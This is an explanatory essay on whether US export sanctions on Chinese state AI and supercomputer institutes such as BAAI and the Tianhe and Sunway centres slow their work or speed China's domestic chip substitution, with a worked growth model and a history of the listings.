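# Do US sanctions on Chinese state AI institutes slow them down or speed up China's own chips?

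## What the sanctions forbid and which institutes they cover

The United States restricts exports to several Chinese state research bodies that build supercomputers or develop artificial intelligence. It does this through the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exporters may not send covered goods, software or technology without a licence. Washington began adding China's supercomputer centres to the list in 2015. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which develops large AI models and publishes them for anyone to use.

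People who support these listings expect them to leave the institutes short of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. People who oppose them expect the institutes to turn to Chinese suppliers, and expect the extra sales to build the industry that will replace American chips, a process economists call domestic substitution. Both can happen at once, since an institute can lose two years of research while its new chip supplier gains a customer.

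Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to any buyer in China, listed or not. These country-wide controls already cut off most of what an AI institute would want from an American supplier. Much of what people say about "sanctions on BAAI" is therefore about rules that apply to every laboratory in China.

### How the Entity List works

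The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, keeps the Entity List, but a committee of several departments decides who goes on it. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the notice that listed BAAI, describes the procedure. Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, whose other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep an institute on the list indefinitely.

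To list a body, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the body has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau doesn't have to consult anyone outside government first. BAAI's listing took effect on 25 March 2025, three days before the notice's publication date.

From that day an exporter needs a licence to send the institute anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export law, even a plain office computer. Exports to unlisted Chinese customers need a licence only if the items are sensitive. The requirement also applies to re-exports from third countries and transfers inside China, so a distributor in Shanghai needs a US licence to sell BAAI an American server from stock. Such a distributor may not apply for one. Malay Mail's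 *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who says that US officials identified dozens of Chinese companies in 2025 for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

The Bureau reviews applications to supply BAAI under a presumption of denial, which means that it will normally refuse them, though an exporter can argue for approval. In the same notice, the Bureau set a stricter "policy of denial" for six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur and for four companies involved in building Chinese supercomputers. US law keeps individual licensing decisions confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often exporters win approval to supply BAAI.

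A listed institute keeps the hardware it already owns. Exporters could still deliver goods that were on their way to BAAI on 25 March 2025, provided they completed the shipment before 24 April. The regulations do not cover published material, so a listed institute can still build its models with open-source software and read other laboratories' papers. The list also does not freeze bank accounts or forbid an American professor to write a paper with a BAAI researcher, as long as no controlled technology is transferred.

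The list also names companies individually. The Bureau listed Inspur's parent group in March 2023 but did not add the six subsidiaries until the March 2025 notice. It listed Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology together with BAAI, and their addresses are on the same floor of the same building. In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close this gap with a rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed bodies. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, estimate that the rule added about 20,000 companies in China alone. Commerce suspended the rule for a year after the American and Chinese presidents met in Busan that October, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a company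 spun off from a listed institute can buy American goods on the same terms as any other Chinese firm, unless the committee lists it separately.

### Chips made outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, and the foreign maker needs a US licence to deliver them to a restricted customer. The rule matters for AI chips because most advanced ones are made outside the US. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models), has relied on a manufacturer in Taiwan, and a Chinese institute that designs its own chip might want to order it from the same manufacturer. Even if that chip contained no American parts, Washington could claim jurisdiction over it because the factory depends on American machines and design software.

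The rule applies to AI and supercomputing bodies marked with "footnote 4" on the Entity List. From 21 October 2022, it covered certain foreign-made items destined for any of these bodies, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). As a result, they also lose foreign products that depend substantially on American technology, tools or components, according to a second law firm's account, Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 36 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2022).

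The footnote applies to BAAI. If BAAI sent a chip design to a foreign factory, such as one in Taiwan, the manufacturer would have to apply to Washington for a licence and would probably be refused. Read literally, the rule may also cover chips made in China on American machines, but a Chinese manufacturer supplying a Chinese institute has little reason to apply for an American licence, so in practice BAAI can still use domestic factories.

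### Listed and unlisted institutes

The table shows the research bodies that matter most for the argument. The Bureau has listed many others, some long before AI became a concern. Northwestern Polytechnical University, for example, has been on the list since 2001.

| Listed | Research body | Footnote 4 at listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; supercomputer centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | No |
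| 2019 | Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | No |
| 8 April 2021 | National supercomputer centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | No |
| 16 December 2022 | Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes |
| 6 January 2025 | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | No |
| 25 March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yes |

The first three rows predate footnote 4. When the Bureau created the footnote in October 2022, it also added it to a group of older entries, including the supercomputer centres. Of the three rows, only Peng Cheng Laboratory does not have it.

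The official grounds have moved from supercomputers towards AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) accuses the four centres of buying American items for work that supports China's military, its weapons of mass destruction programmes, or both. The Bureau's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) lists the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology among 21 bodies that it describes as major AI chip developers, makers and sellers with military ties. Ten of the 21 are companies of the Cambricon group, which designs AI accelerators.

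Peng Cheng Laboratory is a government laboratory in Shenzhen whose work includes training AI models, but AI is not among the stated reasons for sanctioning it. In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses the laboratory and six other bodies of ties to activities such as developing hypersonic weapons and modelling weapons damage, without specifying which body was tied to which activity.

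Three other state institutes are similar enough to serve as comparisons: Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. All three appear to be unlisted. None of them is in the four notices described above for 2021, 2022 and early 2025, or in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), which added two more of the Academy's institutes that September, one for timekeeping and one for aerospace information. The Bureau issues other notices besides these five, so their absence doesn't prove that they are unlisted. The Beijing Machinery Industry Automation Research Institute, which the Bureau listed in December 2022, has a similar name to the Academy's Institute of Automation but is a different body.

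An institute's absence from the list is weak evidence of what US officials think of it. Between 2018 and 2024 the Bureau added names every 35 days on average, but it added none from October 2025 to at least late June 2026, as Koren and Spicher show. According to the Reuters report in Malay Mail, the committee had already approved more than 100 companies for listing, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but Commerce was holding the names back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. When the Bureau resumed additions in November 2026, it listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that it considered likely to pass advanced chips on to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

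The Bureau of Industry and Security accuses BAAI of acquiring American items to support China's military modernisation, and specifically of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the decision to list it a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*). It also said in a statement that its research is open to the public (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

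Neither side has offered much evidence. The Bureau's notice identifies no contract, military customer or shipment. The fact that BAAI publishes its models doesn't rebut the charge, because an army can download them too.

BAAI calls itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" in a statement carried by ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. That describes its legal form, but the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed its creation in 2018. It counts as a state AI institute if that term means a research body that government founded, funds or directs. Readers who put more weight on legal form could reasonably call it a hybrid.

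### What listing adds to the country-wide controls

If BAAI had less computing power in 2026 than it had planned for, most of the shortage would probably have occurred even without the listing.

The country-wide controls apply to products and their uses, whoever the buyer is. The October 2022 package, outlined in Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*, created new licence requirements for advanced computing chips. It also restricted a much wider range of items when the buyer intends them for a chip factory or a supercomputer in China. Alongside the footnote 4 rule, it added two more foreign direct product rules, so that a chip made in Taiwan would not be exempt merely because it never entered the United States. Washington has adjusted the details, but no Chinese institute has been able to import the most advanced accelerators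 freely since then. Neither BAAI nor an unlisted laboratory can simply order Nvidia's H100.

Listing adds five kinds of loss on top of this, some more certain than others.

An institute that is not on the Entity List may buy ordinary processors and servers, as well as accelerators that fall below the thresholds of the country-wide controls. Nvidia designed one such accelerator, the H20, for the Chinese market. A listed institute needs a licence for all of these products. For an institute that trains models, this is probably the largest added effect of being listed. The effect grows whenever Washington relaxes the country-wide controls, even if the Entity List stays the same, because unlisted institutes can then buy more while listed ones still face the presumption of denial.

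Commercial software also needs a licence, including the tools engineers use to lay out chips. Losing access would matter little to an institute that only trains models, since the software for that work is mostly open source. It would hurt the Institute of Computing Technology more, because its field is computer hardware.

American laboratory equipment and its spare parts fall under the same requirement. BAAI presumably needs little of this equipment because it works mainly on models, but Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Academy's physical science institutes may need a lot.

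**Cloud contracts.** An institute that can't import chips can rent them in a data centre abroad, an arrangement known as remote access. US export law has traditionally covered goods, software and technology, but not rented computing time. Chen describes the listing as a bar on American products "or services", which is broader than the licence requirement in the Bureau's notice. Still, a cloud company may well refuse a listed customer rather than risk a violation. In November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule on remote access, which the law firm Wiley Rein describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

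Universities and companies may avoid a listed institute even where the law allows them to work with it. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicts that BAAI's listing will make it harder for countries to cooperate on the risks of AI. The piece appeared a month after the listing, too early to measure any effect.

Put as a formula, with *Y* standing for any outcome one cares about, such as the compute an institute uses in a year:

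added effect of listing = *Y*(country-wide controls and listing) − *Y*(country-wide controls only)

Researchers can observe what happened to BAAI after it was listed in March 2025, but they have to estimate what would have happened without the listing. Comparing BAAI in 2026 with BAAI in 2021 gives the wrong answer because it attributes to the listing the effect of the country-wide controls that arrived in between.

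The dates in the table affect how well each case separates the effect of a listing from that of the country-wide chip controls. When the Bureau listed the supercomputer centres in 2015 and 2021, those controls did not exist, and an unlisted Chinese laboratory could still buy the processors that the centres no longer could. Those listings come much closer to showing the effect of a listing alone, and the centres went on to build machines with Chinese processors. The Institute of Computing Technology is almost useless as a test because it was listed eight weeks after the chip rule. BAAI and Peng Cheng Laboratory spent more than two years under the country-wide controls before they were listed, which provides at least a baseline.

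The obvious way to estimate the missing term is to watch a similar institute that Washington has not listed. Difference-in-differences, the standard method for this, compares the change over time in the sanctioned group with the change in an unsanctioned one. Shanghai AI Laboratory lives under the same country-wide controls as BAAI, so if the two had been moving in parallel before March 2025, a gap that opens afterwards could plausibly come from the listing. There are at least three reasons for caution:

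- The committee doesn't pick institutes at random. If it lists those that already work on chips or for the armed forces, they may have been heading for Chinese hardware regardless.
- Unlisted institutes can read the news. A laboratory that expects to be next may stockpile American parts or switch to Chinese ones early, which makes the listing look weaker than it was.
- The Bureau tends to list institutes together with their suppliers. Three Chinese chip designers joined the list with the four supercomputer centres in 2021, and the Inspur companies joined it with BAAI. An institute that then struggles to get Chinese servers may be suffering from its supplier's listing rather than its own.

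Smuggling may also make an institute's legal position a poor guide to the hardware it has. The Reuters source claims that intermediaries sell restricted chips to universities.

Four outcomes can be checked against public evidence. The first is how much computing power an institute has or can rent, compared with what it would have had without the sanctions. The second is its use of domestic hardware. A model trained on Chinese accelerators is better evidence of this than a partnership with a Chinese chipmaker, because an institute can announce a partnership without using the chips. The third is the number, size and quality of the models it releases, and BAAI has kept releasing models since its listing. The fourth is whether the institute keeps its researchers and their foreign collaborators, and whether it can still recruit.

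The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) that it aimed to limit China's acquisition and development of high-performance computing for military applications. Hardly anyone outside the two governments can observe that, and none of the four outcomes quite matches it. Compute comes closest, but it is also the outcome for which the effects of the country-wide controls and the listing are hardest to separate.

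## Why denial can slow a buyer and still strengthen its domestic suppliers

Most people on both sides accept that losing American chips hurts a Chinese buyer at first. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell think the controls have mainly helped Chinese suppliers. But in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, they concede that the controls slowed the deployment of large AI models in the short run. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese chips improve fast enough to make up the loss, and whether they would have improved as fast without the controls.

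Nearly all of this debate is about the country-wide chip controls and about companies. Only some of the reasoning applies to a listed state institute.

### The case that denial slows AI work

Training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results. A buyer with weaker chips needs more of them for the same job, along with more electricity and floor space. More chips also need more communication, and if the links between them are slow, expensive hardware sits idle until data arrives.

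The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, applies this reasoning to Huawei's Ascend accelerators in its brief *Why Export Controls Work* (2025). The brief describes them as having slower memory and weaker connections than American chips, and immature software. Training therefore takes longer, and laboratories have to settle for smaller or less reliable models.

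Switching chips also takes engineers' time away from research. A laboratory that wrote its code for Nvidia hardware has to rewrite the parts that depend on it, check that the results still match and track down new failures. Much of this work is needed only once, though, and there is less of it as the Chinese supplier's software improves.

FDD's most important claim is probably that a shortage of compute reduces "iteration speed", the rate at which a laboratory can try something, learn from it and try again. A laboratory that can run only one large experiment while its rival runs three has less evidence for choosing the next one, so the loss can compound. FDD says smuggling is a poor remedy because black-market chips arrive in small, irregular batches without warranties, and the next shipment rarely matches the last.

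Clever engineering may partly make up for a shortage of compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek, which produced highly competitive models cheaply through better memory management and artificially generated training data. This weakens the link between chips and results, but a rival with more chips can use the same methods. DeepSeek also trained its best-known models on Nvidia hardware, so its success is evidence that engineering can stretch a limited supply of American chips, but little evidence of how well a laboratory would do on Chinese ones.

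### The case that denial builds an industry

A new chipmaker has trouble finding its first serious customer. Early chips have faults, and the chipmaker can't find most of them until somebody runs real work on the hardware. The first customer has to put up with the delays, and later customers benefit from the fixes. So while Nvidia's products are available, each buyer prefers to let someone else go first, and the chipmaker gets neither the revenue nor the bug reports it needs to make a better second version.

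Denial removes the easy alternative to domestic chips. Shivakumar and colleagues write that Beijing had pressed Chinese firms for decades to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results because foreign ones were generally better. The controls gave those firms their own reason to buy domestic, the fear of being cut off. In this account, the controls aligned customers with domestic suppliers' plans, which Chinese planners had failed to do.

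Chinese suppliers of chipmaking tools had about 10–15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, and their share rose from 25 percent to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to the same authors. But more than a year after the October 2022 controls, the share had hardly moved. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, an earlier study of toolmakers, puts it at 9.6 percent for 2023 and cites an industry estimate of 15 percent. Chinese factories were stockpiling foreign tools, which may have hidden a shift to domestic tools that was already under way.

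Some of the business that American toolmakers lose goes to other foreign suppliers rather than Chinese ones. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, notes that the American share of China's tool imports fell from 23 percent to 9 percent over ten years while total imports reached a record $51.1 billion. Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore supplied most of the increase.

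State money is the other part of the mechanism. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue that Beijing used to spend mostly on factories because it assumed that Western technology would remain available. Once it could no longer assume that, it put far more into semiconductor research. Their main example is Huawei, which seemed headed for irreversible decline when Washington cut it off in 2019 but was selling products with advanced chips again by 2024. Part of that recovery came from evading the controls. The same article reports that Huawei used shell companies to get about two million AI chiplets, the pieces of silicon inside its Ascend processors, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

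Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. In AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), he says the controls gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up. He cited the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. But a seller's share will fall when its government stops it from selling, however good the alternatives are. The figure shows that Chinese suppliers gained customers, but not whether those customers have as much compute as they would have had with Nvidia.

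Huang also worries about software. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who argued the other side, Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Developers tune a popular model to particular hardware, which gives people who want to run the model, including those outside China, a reason to buy that hardware.

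Huang has an obvious interest in this argument. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) recalls his complaint that a $50 billion Chinese market was closed to American industry. He repeated the argument to Congress in December 2026, shortly after Nvidia itself had stopped shipping some approved chips to China. Toolmakers have an interest too. Two equipment companies, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, in which Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the controls push Chinese factories to "design out" American equipment. These interests don't make the mechanism wrong, but they are a reason to want evidence from people who don't sell chips or tools.

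Denial could also slow American chip development. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models how losing Chinese sales could reduce what US chipmakers spend on research. That would affect which country leads in chips, but it would not help a Chinese institute that needs a computer now.

### A model in which both sides are right

Suppose an institute that can buy foreign chips starts with compute *A*, which grows at a rate *g* each year. Without foreign chips it starts from a lower level, *D*, and its compute grows at a rate *h* as domestic chips become better and more plentiful. After *t* years the institute has

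- with access: *A*(1 + *g*)^*t*
- under denial: *D*(1 + *h*)^*t*

If *h* is greater than *g*, the two paths cross at

*t* = ln(*A*/*D*) / ln((1 + *h*)/(1 + *g*))

In this invented example, *A* is 100, *D* is 30 and *g* is 50 percent a year. If denial raises domestic growth to 90 percent, the crossing takes ln(3.33)/ln(1.267), or about 5 years. If it raises domestic growth only to 60 percent, the crossing takes about 19 years.

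| Year | With access | Denied, *h* = 90% | Denied, *h* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 225 | 108 | 77 |
| 5 | 759 | 743 | 315 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 18,393 | 3,299 |

Even with the faster growth, the institute is short of compute for a while. Over years 0 to 4, it has about 40 percent less in total than it would have had with access. In year two, it has half the machines it wanted while its supplier is growing at 90 percent a year, so reports that sanctions slowed the institute and reports that they helped its supplier can both be accurate.

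The crossing time depends heavily on the growth rates. If foreign chips gave the institute 70 percent growth instead of 50, the fast case would take almost 11 years rather than 5. If domestic growth only equalled foreign growth, the institute would never catch up.

To tell whether denial sped up substitution, we also need to know how fast domestic chips would have grown without the sanction, a rate we can call *h*₀. Denial accelerated substitution if the actual growth rate, *h*, is greater than *h*₀. Suppose *h*₀ was 50 percent and denial raised growth to 60 percent. Substitution sped up, but the institute still waits 19 years to recover. Now suppose domestic growth would have been 90 percent in any case. The institute recovers in 5 years, but denial accelerated nothing. Faster substitution and restored capability are different claims, though evidence for one is often offered as evidence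 for the other.

People also disagree about whether denial raises or lowers *h*. Denying China chips gives its chipmakers more customers, but the country-wide controls also restrict chipmaking tools, which makes it harder for them to fill the orders. Shivakumar and colleagues accept that the tool controls have kept Chinese factories from making chips much finer than the 7-nanometre generation, which is several generations old. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* argues that older lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon, still let those factories expand output far faster than Washington expected. China's reported prototype of a replacement for the most advanced machines won't be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest, according to the Center for a New American Security's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production*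 (2025).

FDD goes further and argues that *lifting* the controls would speed up substitution, because Chinese firms would stockpile American parts, take them apart and learn from foreign partners. It doesn't measure this effect, but there is some support for the general idea that access can teach a domestic industry. The CSIS toolmaker study describes how American and other foreign suppliers used to train Chinese chip factories and sometimes did research for them. It also cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which no export control impeded and which built up a network of Chinese suppliers that now serves Tesla's competitors.

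The model is crude because no growth rate stays constant for 19 years, and researchers get less out of a unit of compute on an unfamiliar chip than on a familiar one.

### Whether five years is a long time

A crossing in 2030 could be a success or a failure for the sanctions, depending largely on what happens in AI before then.

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser when the 2022 controls came in, and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. They would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. If progress levels off and copying is easy, controls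 are worth less and could occasionally do harm. They also accept that chip controls become essentially useless if China builds a workable alternative to American hardware.

The AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, expects transformative AI by 2028 and calls the controls "incredibly successful". On the invented figures above, a buyer denied chips in 2025 would have 61 percent of the compute it wanted in 2028 if domestic growth were 90 percent, and 36 percent if growth were 60 percent. Someone who thinks 2028 is decisive can therefore accept all of Huang's claims about Chinese suppliers and still favour denial.

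Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) applies the same test and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI progress had stalled, so under strict controls American firms would lose their largest foreign market for little gain. But models improved a great deal in the months after the piece appeared in February. Its reasoning still holds, and now favours controls. That reasoning would not persuade the Internet Governance Project, which denies that the AI race has a finish line and thinks how widely a country uses AI matters most. On that view, a lead of a few years makes little difference, and the lasting result is the supplier that emerges afterwards.

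### What Beijing wanted before the sanctions

Defenders of the controls answer the charge that they backfired by saying China was already trying to build a domestic chip industry. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, says Chinese leaders had made this a top priority before anyone contemplated the controls. The record supports this, since Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. In September 2015 it published targets for chipmaking tools, including a 30 percent domestic share of the equipment for 20–14 nanometre chips by 2025 and Chinese-made versions of the most advanced lithography machines by 2030.

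This shows that *h*₀ was above zero, but not that *h* equals *h*₀, because a government can want something for years and then get it faster when the country's chip buyers are frightened. The old targets lend some support to the other side, since wanting domestic chips was plainly not enough to meet them. Shivakumar and colleagues put the domestic share of Chinese chip consumption at about 30 percent in 2025, against a target of 70 percent.

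A change in trend could help separate the effects of the old policy from a response to sanctions. The CSIS toolmaker study found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. That is hard to reconcile with a boom caused by the 2022 controls. The study suggests that the controls may have cut off foreign help or that stockpiling may have delayed orders for Chinese tools, but its data can't show which.

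The growth trend from before the October 2022 controls is also an unreliable baseline, because some of that growth was already a response to American sanctions. In April 2018 Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips, and Chinese leaders treated it as a turning point. The memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its production in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to it. More than 800 staff from YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. A comparison that starts in October 2022 leaves out this earlier response.

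Comparing industries that Washington restricted with ones it left alone does not isolate the effect of controls. China has made its greatest progress in unrestricted industries, such as solar cells and electric cars, but Washington restricts the products that are hardest to make, so one would expect slower progress on those even without controls. A fair comparison needs products of similar difficulty, or similar firms of which only some faced sanctions. Economists have tried to construct such a comparison from company accounts.

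The best evidence that denial had driven Chinese laboratories to buy domestic chips would be a return to Nvidia as soon as Washington allowed it. Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, a powerful but not leading accelerator, could have tested this, but Beijing discouraged purchases. By June 2026 it had still not approved imports, according to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026). Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does and will buy American chips when that suits it, so strict controls slow its AI and do the United States little harm. That seems right about policy in 2026, but it leaves open whether Beijing would have been so wary of the H200 without the earlier US measures against ZTE and Huawei and the chip controls of October 2022.

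### How an institute differs from a company

A company that trains worse models loses customers and the money they would have provided for its next machines, so it has a strong reason to find compute wherever it can. By March 2026, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips, costing more than $2.5 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by the Internet Governance Project. State institutes seldom have that much money, and foreign cloud companies may not want to serve those on the Entity List.

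An institute such as BAAI, which gives its models away, has no comparable sales to lose. Slower hardware delays its papers, limits the size of its models and perhaps drives away some of its researchers. Those losses don't bankrupt it, so it can stay on poor machines for longer than a company could. Its funders can also choose its hardware. A ministry or city government can pay for a domestic cluster and assign the institute time on it, as the state did with processors for the supercomputer centres. Beijing instructs companies too, and Bresnick reports that it told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. But a company can resist an order that threatens its income more easily than an institute that lives on public money can resist its funders.

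A single institute is a small customer for a chipmaker. Bresnick cites reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. A hypothetical order of 3,000 would be 0.4 percent of that output, too little to sustain a supplier. The institute may be more valuable as a tester. Its researchers can spend months finding faults in a new chip and writing software for it, and if they publish the software, every later buyer benefits.

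So the added effect of listing probably falls mostly on *D*, the institute's own starting point, and hardly at all on *h*. Changing an industry's growth takes the country-wide controls, which redirect the orders of ByteDance, Alibaba and everyone else. The exception is when action against one company frightens others, as when the treatment of ZTE changed the plans of firms that Washington hadn't touched. A listing could in principle work the same way, but by the time BAAI joined the list, Chinese buyers had little left to learn about the risk of relying on American chips, because they had already seen the country-wide controls.

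## The supercomputer centres, 2015 to 2026

Washington first listed Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015, seven years before the country-wide chip controls, and stopped Intel from supplying China's fastest computer. A year later China had a computer almost three times as fast that ran on its own processors. People who think sanctions build Chinese industry often cite this example, but the two computers belonged to different programmes, and engineers were working on the faster one's processor well before the ban.

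### From Intel to Chinese processors

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, built Tianhe-2 for the supercomputer centre in Guangzhou. In June 2013 the machine took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, at 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 million billion calculations a second. The ranking measures the speed a machine sustains on Linpack, a test that involves solving a very large set of linear equations. Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes, or separate computers, each with two ordinary Intel processors and three Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors. NUDT intended to replace the coprocessors, which did most of the arithmetic, with Intel's next model, Knights Landing, according to *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017).

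In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur. Intel applied and Commerce refused, according to the company's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*. On 18 February 2015 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security listed NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gives the reason: NUDT had used American parts to build Tianhe-2 and its predecessor, Tianhe-1A, and US officials believed that both machines served "nuclear explosive activities". The terms of this listing were milder than those of BAAI's, because the Bureau promised to review licence applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, but this would help NUDT little if the Bureau would not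 license the Intel parts.

That July, Lu Yutong, who led the design of the Tianhe machines, told a conference in Germany that Tianhe-2 would get a Chinese coprocessor instead. Before the coprocessor arrived, Sunway TaihuLight, at the centre in Wuxi, overtook Tianhe-2 to rank first among the world's supercomputers in June 2016, with 93 petaflops. Feldman (2016) reported in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that it had 40,960 Chinese SW26010 processors and no American ones.

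NUDT disclosed the details of its own upgrade, Tianhe-2A, in September 2017. The Chinese coprocessor, the Matrix-2000, was to raise the machine's peak speed from 54.9 to 94.97 petaflops. (Peak speed is what the chips could do if they never waited for data, so it is always higher than the Linpack score.) HPCwire (2017) reports that each Matrix-2000 has a peak of 2.4576 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop) and that the finished machine has 35,584 of them. Together they supply about 87 petaflops, or 92 percent of the total. The rest comes from Intel processors of the same model NUDT used in 2013.

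NUDT's upgrade required 3,584 more of those Intel processors after the listing, because it increased the number of nodes from 16,000 to 17,792, with two Intel processors in each. The extra processors may have been spares. But NUDT also had other ways to buy American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) accuses the university of buying goods since 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list.

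### The listings of 2019 and 2021

The same June 2019 notice added that name and those addresses to NUDT's entry and put the university under a presumption of denial. It also listed the other two organizations leading China's work on exascale computers, which reach 1,000 petaflops. One was the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military and developed the Sunway line. The other was Sugon, a computer maker whose affiliate Hygon designs x86 processors, the kind that Intel and AMD sell.

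In April 2021 the Bureau listed four more centres, including those in Wuxi and Shenzhen, together with three chip designers. One of these, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, had produced TaihuLight's processor. Another, Phytium, designed processors for the Tianhe line and had TSMC make them in Taiwan.

Phytium's case shows that a listing can restrict a company more than its legal terms require. The Bureau had not applied the foreign direct product rule, which it had already used to keep Huawei out of TSMC's factories. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Phytium could keep buying from TSMC, according to Caixin Global's *US Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021). But about a week after the listing, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium, according to another unnamed source cited in Feng and Pan's South China Morning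 Post story, *US-China tech war* (2021). Phytium then had to supply its server products from a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips. Chinese factories could not yet produce such chips in bulk, according to the same story. The Bureau made the restriction formal in October 2022, when it attached footnote 4 to the supercomputer centres.

This loss was more serious than the loss of Intel's coprocessors. After 2015 NUDT could respond to a ban on American chips by designing its own, but a designer without a factory needs a manufacturer willing to make its chips. Chips are often called Chinese only because Chinese engineers designed them, so a machine that uses them may still depend on foreign manufacturing.

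### Machines that China did not enter, and one that it did

By then China probably had two exascale computers. OceanLight, TaihuLight's successor at Wuxi, reportedly ran Linpack at 1.05 exaflops in March 2021, more than a year before the first American machine passed one exaflop in the TOP500. Tianhe-3, which combined Phytium processors with an improved version of the Matrix-2000, reportedly had the same peak speed as OceanLight, 1.3 exaflops. China submitted neither result for ranking, and both figures come from a single anonymous source in the United States. OceanLight certainly existed, since Chinese researchers described a quantum simulation that used about 42 million of its cores.

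The April 2021 listing can't have prompted China to build these machines, because they were already running a few weeks before it. The listing may help explain why China kept quiet about them, if officials thought publicity would invite more sanctions, but this is a guess. The consultancy Thesigers predicted in its briefing *High performance computing in US-China relations* (2015) that cutting ties between American and Chinese developers would make China's machines harder to observe.

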